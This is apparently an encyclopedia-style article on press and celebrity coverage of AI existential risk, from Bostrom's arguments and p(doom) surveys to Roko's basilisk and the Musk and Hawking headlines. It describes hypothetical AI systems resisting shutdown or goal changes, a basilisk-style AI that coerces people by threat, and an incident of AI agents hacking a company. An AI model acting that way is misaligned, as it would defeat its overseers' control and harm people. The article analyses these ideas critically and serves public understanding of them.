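# How the press, celebrities and technology billionaires have received ideas about AI catastrophe

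## What the arguments claim and how to compare them with their coverage

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good described one part of this idea, a machine that improves its own design and then uses the improvement to improve itself again. From around 2000 a few philosophers and programmers developed such ideas into detailed arguments, mostly in papers and on internet forums with few readers. The wider public heard the arguments later and usually at second hand, through newspaper stories, remarks by billionaires, open letters, films and television interviews. Readers need some knowledge of the original arguments to judge those versions.

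### The argument in its careful form

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument for existential risk in steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine. The standard illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food. Whatever goal the machine ends up with, certain intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, will help it achieve that goal. If the machine is also good at designing AI, it may improve itself repeatedly and become a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. If its makers then notice it doing something they never intended and try to stop it or change its goal, it has a reason to resist, and it would probably succeed because it plans and persuades better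 than they do. Researchers call the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend "alignment", and the argument is about what happens if alignment fails in a system this powerful.

In these arguments, a machine could wipe people out without hating them. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, once wrote that the more probable danger is a machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing some other goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage alongside a similar one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

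The arguments depend heavily on two claims in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so a highly intelligent system could have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. A system has a reason to preserve itself because it can't advance its goal if it no longer exists. It has a reason to prevent changes to its goal because it is less likely to achieve that goal if someone replaces it. It also has reasons to seek greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, since these help with almost any goal.

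Bostrom qualified both claims. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. He allows that people might deliberately build a superintelligence that values human welfare, although he thinks it would probably be easier to build one that only calculates the digits of pi. The case for unlimited resource gathering is strongest for a system with mature technology and no rivals. Gathering unlimited resources may not be worthwhile for a system that faces equally powerful competitors. Even where the reasons for gathering resources apply, they indicate what a system would seek but not how it would do so.

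The best-known illustration, which predates that paper, comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom imagined well-meaning programmers who mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists attempts to change its goal. The "paperclip maximizer" shows that a machine can be extremely intelligent without having sensible goals, and that its competence can make a mistake in those goals fatal. The example is not a prediction that anyone will build such a machine, that real systems will fix on one simple goal, or that disaster will come by a given date. Bostrom listed it next to quite different failures, such as builders who make the machine serve only themselves. Readers who know only the paperclip example would hardly expect the paper's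 conclusion that the overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help against other dangers such as nanotechnology weapons.

Critics dispute different parts of the argument. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Her view bears on the main practical question, which is how likely a system people actually train is to end up with goals they would reject. It does not quite contradict the orthogonality thesis, which is about possibility. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that a scientific claim must be open to disproof and that predictions of extinction are not. In the same report, Eric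 Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, argues that a design for a deadly virus is hard to turn into a working one, because the sequence, the temperature and the order of assembly all have to be right.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support. A considerable share of the papers tied loss of control to a machine becoming conscious or self-aware, which Bostrom's version of the argument does not require. The criticism is fair to those papers but applies less directly to the argument itself, because the review left out the books, reports and forum posts where the reviewers say most of the debate takes place.

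AI could also contribute to a catastrophe without superintelligence or an unintended goal. Swoboda and colleagues treat accidents and misuse as a separate category, which includes a small group using AI to design a pathogen. They cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers had a system built to find medicines generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons. News stories about "AI killing everyone" frequently switch between misuse and loss of control without saying so, though the evidence and remedies differ.

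### Three statements that reports merge

A person can consistently believe any one of these three claims while doubting the others: present AI systems are dangerous, future AI systems could end human control, and extinction is likely. Evidence for one may be weak evidence for the next.

The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) illustrates what worriers have long feared with an incident from that summer, in which some 700 OpenAI agents hacked into another company. The incident is good evidence that present systems can do serious harm nobody asked for, and it makes the fear about future systems more credible. It does not show that a future system could defeat humanity as a whole, much less that it probably will. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told Scripps News that he thinks extinction is the most likely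 outcome, but that conclusion depends on the rest of his argument.

A headline can combine separate claims in a few words. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Such a loss would be grave, but it differs from extinction because people who have lost control of their future may still be alive. Headline writers can also include the condition attached to a claim, as Scribner (2026) shows by following *Here's how AI could kill us all* with "(if the worst fears come true)".

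The word "catastrophic" causes similar trouble. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, including unemployment and environmental harm. The experts judged that, if matters continue as they are, 18 of the 24 each have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Examples of such an outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A reporter could write "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2030" with every word correct, but most readers would picture something other than what the experts were asked about.

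### What p(doom) measures

p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It began as shorthand among people who discussed the subject online, and newspapers took it up in 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures that run from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist of Meta, through 20% for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist.

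This spread partly reflects real disagreement about how fast AI will advance, how hard alignment is, and whether governments and companies would react in time, but it also arises because people are answering different questions. Christiano is listed at 46%, the probability he gave in April 2023 that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the probability of an AI takeover at about 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, is listed at 10–20%, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* puts him at 50%. Both figures have a basis in what he said in June 2024, when he put his own impression above 50% but came down to 10–20% after allowing for the views of others.

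In a survey, at least, many people answer the same question. In 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, with several colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In one version, respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. A journalist could accurately report either figure, though the mean is more than three times the median.

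In the same team's next survey, in December 2024, the median rose to 10%, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and the survey's leaders think it underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies. Wording also strongly affected other answers in that survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the equivalent date for when every occupation could be automated at 2098.

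The choice of respondents also matters. When the organizers of a Harvard event asked their audience a slightly altered version of the extinction question, the median answer was around 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap to the audience having chosen to attend, the changed wording and the passage of more than two years. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the researchers' question to 241 language models, so "10%" can now refer to the output of software as well as to the median of a survey of people.

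The Irish Times took two sets of forecasters' figures from a book by the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* adds figures from a 2026 panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). The table lists these beside the researchers' answers.

| Who answered | What counted | By when | Answer | Source |
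|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | No date | Median 10% | Portfolio |
| Nine expert forecasters, 2023 | A catastrophe that kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% | The Irish Times |
| 89 superforecasters and other experts | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | The Irish Times |
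| Panel of experts, 2026 | An event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | 2050 | Median 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |

The nine forecasters' figure is eighty times the superforecaster group's. Véliz concludes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She may be right, but the nine forecasters' estimate covered an extra century and used a less severe definition of catastrophe, so the gap between the figures overstates the disagreement by an unknown amount. In September 2026, Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable and, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." A p(doom) figure summarises somebody's judgement, and readers need its date and its definition of catastrophe to know what that judgement was about.

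### The people involved

The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, where many of these arguments were first developed. Effective altruists try to do the most good with given resources, and their movement has funded much of the work on AI risk. The two groups overlap, and the press often treats them as one. Company researchers work at firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so some of the people warning about AI also build it. "Doomer" is an often derisive label for anyone in these groups who takes AI catastrophe seriously.

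Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and argue that warnings of catastrophe do harm. Other critics, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, are concerned with present harms like surveillance, biased systems and poor working conditions. Many of them also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from these problems.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one programmatic text from each of three camps. MIRI calls for a halt or strict international limits, the investor Marc Andreessen calls for freedom to build, and the Distributed AI Research Institute calls for the right to refuse harmful systems even when they are feasible. One text is a small sample of a camp's views, and the boundaries between camps are unclear. Bareis and colleagues say Andreessen's political ties helped bring existential risk into US policymaking, which is hard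 to reconcile with a manifesto that treats such fears as an obstacle.

### Four questions for each episode

The episodes from 2010 to 2026 range from a forum post to a Hollywood film, but the same four questions apply to each: what the original claim was, how the press, a celebrity or a politician reported it, what was lost or added in the retelling, and what happened afterwards.

Mockery means treating a claim or its holders as ridiculous instead of answering the claim. Oldenburg and Papyshev find it in Andreessen's manifesto, where he dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists" and links their worries to Frankenstein and the Terminator.

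Amplification means that a claim gains a larger audience or more standing because of who repeats it, without any new evidence. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues note that she took the words from a public statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. She added no argument, but the warning now had the Commission's backing.

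A retelling misrepresents its source when it changes the claim by dropping a condition, altering a number or date, or presenting a hypothetical as an event. A Los Angeles Times summary, for example, changed "within the next decade" to "this decade". Misrepresentation can also make a claim look weaker. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the leader of the researcher surveys complains that misunderstandings have led people to underrate her methods.

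These categories do not sort coverage into good and bad. IFLScience reported the 2023 survey under a headline about "a chance" that AI could destroy humanity and included the researchers' wide range of views. The coverage was accurate, but it also brought the claim to many people who would never open the survey. Mockery can also target a weak argument. The Irish Times column joked that nobody need bother with a pension if extinction is so close, making fun of a number that Hinton himself admits nobody knows how to estimate.

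## Roko's basilisk: from a deleted forum post to celebrity gossip

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did too little to bring it about. A LessWrong user called Roko posted it in July 2010. The argument is called a basilisk because hearing it supposedly puts a person in danger. The basilisk of European legend kills with a glance, and David Langford's science fiction story "BLIT" (1988) used the word for an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. Other LessWrong users mostly rejected the argument, and the case for existential risk doesn't depend on it. The thought experiment still reached a webcomic, a television comedy and the gossip columns.

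### What Roko argued

The post appeared on 23 July under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". RationalWiki, a site often critical of LessWrong, quotes long passages from it in the article *Roko's basilisk*. Roko was then a respected and prolific contributor and an intern at the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. He wrote for people who already worried about existential risk and wondered how much money they owed to the cause.

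The AI in Roko's post is benevolent. It follows Yudkowsky's suggestion that a superintelligence should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the goals people would settle on after further moral progress.

1. More than 150,000 people die every day, and the AI could save many of them. It would therefore prefer that people had built it sooner.
2. Donations to the people working on the problem make a good outcome likelier and might bring it closer.
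3. The AI can't reach into the past. But some people alive today can try to predict what it will do, and the prospect of punishment might move them to give more.
4. The AI might therefore have committed itself to punishing those who knew about existential risk and gave less than all their disposable income. It would spare people who knew nothing, since a threat they had never thought of couldn't have influenced them.
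5. People who had considered this very argument would be the likeliest targets, because they were best placed to foresee the punishment.

Roko called this "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". He imagined a future of plenty for people who had ignored the problem and "a living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those who had worked on it. If a donor had died by then, the AI could punish a simulated copy, which is a threat only to someone who thinks of the copy as himself.

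Roko proposed two ways to avoid the AI's punishment. A donor could buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to giving away any winnings. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of the donor would win, and Roko thought that this would count as paying up. Alternatively, the AI's designers could replace Yudkowsky's goal with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. Roko was objecting to a particular design for a benevolent AI, but people who later retold his argument usually presented it as a reason to help build one.

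### The decision theory it needs

By the time the AI exists, people have already given their money or kept it, so punishing them looks pointless. Roko got around this with an idea from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The LessWrong wiki article *Roko's basilisk* introduces the idea through the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the standard account, players consider only what their choice causes. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does ($15 instead of $10, or $1 instead of nothing), so both defect and get $1 each.

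But suppose the other player is an exact copy of you. You will both make the same choice, so you will each get $10 if you cooperate and $1 if you defect. Causal decision theory still recommends defecting because it treats the two choices as independent. Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, in which an agent takes into account that the choices will match even though neither causes the other. Two agents who follow this theory, and who know that about each other, can cooperate without a contract or a referee, even if they live at different times.

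Roko noticed that the same link could be used to make a threat. In the wiki's example, the earlier agent is Alice and the later one is Bob. Bob's program makes him do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice has read the program before Bob exists, so she has a reason to pay. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he would see no point in punishing a decision Alice had already made, and she would learn this from his program and keep her money. If he followed timeless decision theory, he might punish her anyway, because her choice depended on her prediction of his. In Roko's post, the future AI is in Bob's position and the donors are in Alice's.

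### Why the threat fails

Commenters on LessWrong objected that an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for the past. Torture uses up resources, and no later event can cause an earlier donation. This objection is decisive for anyone who accepts causal decision theory, but Yudkowsky conceded in 2014 that most theories that allow cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also weaken it.

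A harder problem for Roko's argument is that nobody can read a future superintelligence's program as Alice read Bob's. A donor who merely believes in the punishment gives as much as one who will really suffer it, so the AI would do best to let people believe the threat and never use resources to carry it out. Only someone who understood the AI well enough to tell a sincere threat from a bluff could give it a reason to follow through. Yudkowsky wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" had the knowledge to become a victim of this blackmail, even if they tried.

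People can also refuse to give in. If the AI correctly predicts that a person will ignore threats, it has no reason to threaten them, because doing so can't produce a donation. If it can't predict the person correctly, it lacks the link to the past that the argument requires. In a separate discussion of threats, Yudkowsky described a way to refuse without rejecting every deal. Two people must agree on how to split some money or both get nothing, and one demands $6 where $5 would be fair. The other agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then yields slightly less than $5 on average ($6 × 5/6 = $5), so the person making it would do better by asking for the fair amount.

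Nobody has formally proved that agents who follow timeless decision theory, or its successors, would resist blackmail. According to the LessWrong wiki, nobody has proved that they would give in either, and a theory whose followers gave in would probably be the wrong theory of rational choice. The lack of a proof matters less because the AI's program would be unreadable whichever theory is right.

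The argument also resembles Pascal's wager, in which the mathematician Blaise Pascal reasoned that people should devote themselves to God because the possible reward and punishment far outweigh the sacrifices of a religious life. Critics usually reply that there could be other gods, including one who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, a future AI might punish everyone who helped to build it. If people have no reason to think one AI that might punish them is much more likely than another, they have no reason to obey any of them. Yudkowsky made this point in the original discussion, and RationalWiki reports that Roko also made it in 2020.

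### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky first responded furiously, calling Roko an idiot and writing in capitals that people should not think in detail about whether superintelligences might blackmail them, since only such thinking could give the superintelligences a motive to follow through. He said he was banning the post to avoid creating that motive and to prevent "horrible nightmares". Roko had mentioned that one person at the Singularity Institute already had nightmares about the idea. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky deleted the post and all the discussion beneath it within four hours. In a further comment, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and that he hoped its contents were false.

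Roko left the site, then returned briefly in December 2010 to say that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. He put the probability of the harm at around 1 in 500. Moderators kept removing references to the basilisk. One user tried to stop them by threatening to make a global catastrophe slightly more likely each time they censored a post. The user planned to do this by e-mailing right-wing bloggers in the hope of getting a harmful regulation passed. Yudkowsky didn't yield, which was consistent with his views on blackmail.

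Yudkowsky gave a fuller account on Reddit on 4 August 2014, according to the reference list of *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a journal article that treats such thought experiments as implicit religion. He wrote that he had been shocked that somebody had thought of an idea that would supposedly get people tortured and immediately published it. He said he had never believed that an AI built to pursue humanity's considered wishes would torture anyone. But he had worried that some unknown variant of the argument might work, and saw no reason to expose people to the idea when they could gain nothing from it. He also admitted yelling at Roko "very foolishly", without making clear that he thought Roko was wrong.

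This account agrees with only part of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2010. In his original comment, he doubted that anyone knew enough to be at risk, but he also claimed that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things". A reader who saw only that comment could reasonably conclude that he thought there was a real danger, and he later said he did think this about the general class of ideas. He never accepted Roko's conclusion about benevolent AI, and the ban was no evidence that the other users did.

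The ban on discussing the basilisk lasted until October 2015. Many of the deleted comments were refutations, so anxious readers lost access to the arguments most likely to reassure them. Outsiders could see that the forum had banned the topic, but not that its users had mostly found the argument unconvincing.

A 2016 survey of LessWrong's scattered readership asked whether people had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 79.4% said no, 8.8% said yes, and 11.8% said yes but only because they worried about everything. The respondents were self-selected, and a person can feel anxious about an argument while believing it is wrong, so the survey doesn't measure how many accepted it. It does suggest that only a minority feared the basilisk. RationalWiki's editors wrote their article on it after distressed readers e-mailed them for help. In 2013 Michael Anissimov,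 formerly MIRI's advocacy director, called people foolish for not taking the idea seriously.

### RationalWiki and Slate

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong about an idea so horrible that the forum had to censor it. "Yes they really do believe that", the editor wrote. Because LessWrong had banned the subject, RationalWiki remained the main source on it for several years. According to the LessWrong wiki, RationalWiki's editors struggled with Roko's reasoning and took the argument as support for Yudkowsky's programme.

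A 2021 copy of RationalWiki's article still shows traces of that reading. It begins by presenting the basilisk as a reason to accept certain ideas about superintelligence or to fund their development. Much further down, it correctly says that Roko wanted to expose a possible flaw in Yudkowsky's proposal. The introduction also says that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky considers the basilisk true, although some users took the argument quite seriously. Writers who relied on RationalWiki therefore had access to a correction of the most common mistake.

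In June 2014 a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, repeated RationalWiki's statements about distressed readers and about users trying to erase evidence of themselves so that a future AI couldn't copy them. The post joked that its own readers might now face eternal torture. On 17 July, Slate published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

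Auerbach correctly explained, as many later writers did not, that Yudkowsky censored the basilisk because he considered the idea dangerous, not because he expected the AI to exist. But he also called it a "big deal for the LessWrong people" and claimed that at least some of them believed everything the argument needs. According to the LessWrong wiki, neither Slate nor the writers who repeated this claim offered any evidence for it beyond the deletions. The wiki's editors have an interest in the forum's reputation, and "at least some" is a modest claim that the e-mails to RationalWiki make plausible. However, a few frightened people came to represent the whole forum. Auerbach then resorted to mockery, quoting a friend's remark that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism".

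In November 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in the hidden caption of a cartoon. In the LessWrong thread *Todays xkcd*, one user complained that Yudkowsky's reaction had spread the idea to more people and that "it tars LW's reputation". The episode is an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it.

### A pun and a romance

In 2015 the Canadian musician Grimes named a character "Rococo Basilisk" in the video for her song "Flesh Without Blood". The name combines Roko's basilisk with rococo, the ornate style of eighteenth-century France. Grimes told the music channel Fuse that the character was "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence" and resembled Marie Antoinette.

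Three years later Elon Musk, who had already been warning the public about AI, thought of the same pun. In May 2018 the gossip publication Page Six, citing an unnamed insider, reported that he was about to tweet it when he found that Grimes had already made it, and that he then wrote to her. The insider said that the two "were both poking fun at AI". Other sites also ran the story, including Fox News as *Tesla CEO Elon Musk is quietly dating musician Grimes*. On 7 May, the day they appeared together at the Met Gala in New York, Musk tweeted "Rococo basilisk", as Stereogum's *Elon Musk Is Dating Grimes?* (2018) recorded.

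Many readers now first encountered an argument about AI in coverage of a celebrity romance. Some writers hardly tried to explain it. W Magazine's *RED CARPET OFFICIAL* said that most people wouldn't find the joke funny even with a full explanation, and wrongly said that Grimes's original version had appeared on Twitter. A columnist for Maclean's, the Canadian magazine, claimed that the couple had single-handedly taken the basilisk from internet forums into the mainstream media. That overlooks Slate's earlier coverage and the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*, in which a character had decided only weeks earlier to work on an AI for fear that it would otherwise punish him.

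The romance brought the argument much more attention, and other outlets hurried to explain the reference. According to Live Science's explainer, *This Horrifying AI Thought Experiment Got Elon Musk a Date* (2018), Roko's original post had mentioned Musk as the sort of person the AI would favor, because he was changing important industries single-handedly.

### What the explainers changed

Vice and The Conversation also published explainers, the latter titled *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*. The table compares these two versions, and three others from the same month, with Roko's post.

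| Retelling | Its version | Roko's post |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, from Page Six | An AI that "lords over the world" could punish those who did not help create it | The AI is benevolent and spares people who never knew |
| Live Science | The AI might punish everyone who didn't contribute, perhaps with "eternal torment" | Only people who knew are at risk, as Live Science explains further down |
| Vice | The AI would kill people who didn't help | The AI would punish them, as an incentive to donate |
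| The Conversation | We are "certain" that AI will become self-aware and all-powerful | A benevolent AI may arrive, and if so it may punish |
| Maclean's | A "malevolent" AI threatens people with torture | The AI is benevolent |

Making the AI malevolent removes what was strange about Roko's post, the idea that a machine with good intentions might have a reason to be cruel. Vice's change from punishment to killing also alters the argument. Vice explained that the AI would eliminate people who impeded progress towards human good. Removing obstacles makes little sense as a reason for an AI that already exists to harm people for not having built it.

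The Conversation stated as certain a claim that had been hedged with two "may"s. It also added the possibility that we already live in a simulation run by the AI. Roko's post didn't use this idea, which Stuart Armstrong had discussed on LessWrong earlier in 2010.

Several of the writers joked that their readers were now in danger. Vice called them "technically implicated", and Live Science and Maclean's made similar jokes and apologised. Readers would be in danger only if the argument were sound. A later IFLScience explainer, *Roko's Basilisk*, gave the supposed danger to readers as one of the reasons for the ban. That is close to the motive Yudkowsky stated in 2010, but the article leaves out his later explanation and so suggests that he thought the argument was sound.

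When retellings suggested that Yudkowsky or his forum believed in the basilisk, they usually did so by leaving facts out. The Conversation quoted his insults at length but omitted his explanation on Reddit and other users' objections. Live Science and Vice reported what he said on Reddit, and Live Science made it clear that he didn't expect a well-designed AI to torture people. The Maclean's column was the most mocking of the five retellings in the table, calling the idea "outlandish, dumb and easy to dismiss", but it was the only one to mention that other LessWrong users had disputed it, and it gave their main objection.

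### The basilisk as a judgement on AI-risk research

By 2020 the basilisk was basically a meme for mocking LessWrong or "tech geeks more broadly", according to *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* (2020), a post on Freethought Blogs. The blogger admitted that it wasn't clear how seriously anyone had taken the idea, but few of the people who used it for mockery acknowledged that uncertainty. The LessWrong wiki raises the concern that the association with the basilisk may put off conventional computer scientists, though it adds that strange ideas attract some people too.

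The basilisk has also come up in connection with the Zizians, a group linked to several killings that the press began to cover widely in 2025. Roko had urged frightened donors to buy a lottery ticket, not to hurt anyone, but a group member's fear of the basilisk might still help to explain that person's conduct. That fear would be poor evidence about the thousands of people who read the same forum, and no evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

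The programmer Carl Brown, who runs the channel Internet of Bugs, used the basilisk against AI-risk arguments in general while attacking *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) reproduces the passage with approval. Brown called the basilisk a "belief", noted that it came from Yudkowsky's website, and presented it as an example of "what kind of crazy underlies all this SuperAI nonsense". He acknowledged that some people who fear AI reject every version of the basilisk. He also repeated Slate's statement that Roko's post had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. Roko had mentioned one person with nightmares, and Yudkowsky had written of psychological damage to some readers.

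Brown argues more persuasively that even people who hear that they needn't fear the basilisk come away imagining an impossibly powerful machine, and that this affects how they think about AI afterwards. That may well be true. But the basilisk doesn't represent the book's argument, because the two start from opposite assumptions. Roko asked what might go wrong if people succeeded in giving a superintelligence humanity's own goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people don't know how to do that, and their conclusion requires neither timeless decision theory nor a machine that tortures copies of the dead.

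## Musk, Hawking and the Terminator pictures, 2014 to 2017

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, four years after Roko's post, developed at length the case he had made in his papers. Much of the public heard about this case from celebrities who recommended the book or shared his concern. On 2 August 2014 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and wrote, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates soon voiced similar worries, and Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* introduced the subject by naming all three men.

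### The demon and the end of the human race

Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes Musk's answer to a question about AI at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014. He said that if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", it was "probably that". He was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight "just to make sure that we don't do something very foolish". He then said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and recalled the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon.

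Reporters repeated Musk's comparison of AI to a demon but left out much of his hedging. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, wrote that Musk had given his warning "in no uncertain terms", although he had offered it as a guess. ITPro's *Elon Musk describes AI as 'summoning the devil'* misquoted him in its headline and compared the danger to nuclear war, apparently with the August tweet in mind. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against ‘summoning the demon’ of AI* recast the purpose of regulation as stopping machines from "enslaving humanity" and claimed that Musk wanted nothing to do with AI. In fact, he had invested in the AI company Vicarious, alongside Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher, and said he wanted to "keep an eye" on the field.

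Musk's comparison of AI to a demon fits one part of Bostrom's argument, that people may fail to control what they make. It fits the rest poorly, because a paperclip maximizer would be indifferent to people rather than wicked like a demon.

Hawking's warning came in a BBC interview on 2 December 2014, when he was asked about new software that used a basic form of AI to help him speak. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) gives his answer more fully than most reports. He said that the primitive forms of AI already in use "have proved very useful", but that he thought "full" AI, meaning a machine that could match or surpass people, "could spell the end of the human race".

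The BBC's headline, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, left out the question Hawking was answering, his praise for existing AI and the word "full". The article included all three and quoted a more hopeful expert, Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. AFP added a comparison to the *Terminator* films, and City A.M.'s *Stephen Hawking* opened with a "robot revolution", though Hawking's warning mentioned no robots.

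The headlines didn't exaggerate how worried Hawking was. He also said that full AI "would take off on its own" and that humans "would be superseded". But he didn't explain why such a machine's goals would conflict with human ones, the step alignment researchers care about most. Readers had to supply a motive themselves, and the motive in the films was malice.

### An open letter about research

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation concerned with threats to humanity's survival, held a private conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. About 70 researchers attended. According to CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded it. An open letter followed on 11 January.

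The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is mild and doesn't mention extinction. The signatories noted steady progress in AI, described the end of disease and poverty as "not unfathomable", and recommended "expanded research" to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". The letter's darkest passages are a phrase about "avoiding potential pitfalls" and the remark that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An accompanying document listed research topics such as employment, privacy and autonomous weapons, and had a section on superintelligence.

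Most of the early signatories listed in CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) were AI scientists and safety researchers. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Yampolskiy all signed, though LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates of p(doom) lie at opposite extremes. A signature therefore showed that someone wanted the research, but showed almost nothing about how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

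The headlines gave a different impression. They included the BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* (2015), Statt's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015) at CNET, and Gorey's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity* (2015) at the Irish site Silicon Republic. The Independent's headline, *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research*, was short but accurate. The table compares the five versions with the letter.

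| Outlet | How it presented the letter | What the letter contains |
|---|---|---|
| CNET | A precaution against a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" | No such scenario |
| BBC | A pledge to "rein in" AI research | A recommendation to expand research on safety and benefits |
| Silicon Republic | A promise that AI "won't end humanity", and a push for more regulation | No promise and no mention of regulation |
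| Live Science | A warning not to let AI "take over" | A request for systems that "do what we want them to do" |
| The Independent | A call for research to avoid AI's dangers | The same, with more about benefits |

The pictures added to the misunderstanding. Silicon Republic used a picture of a Terminator. A blog post that reproduced CNET's story, *And just how do you stop every government or scientist* (2015), includes a photograph of an ape-like robot, with a caption suggesting it might explore the moon or be "a stepping stone toward humanity's destruction". Even sober articles had robots at the top. The science site Phys.org illustrated *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) with a humanoid robot. It put a Terminator mural above *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* (2015), an article by Toby Walsh, an AI professor who had signed the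 letter.

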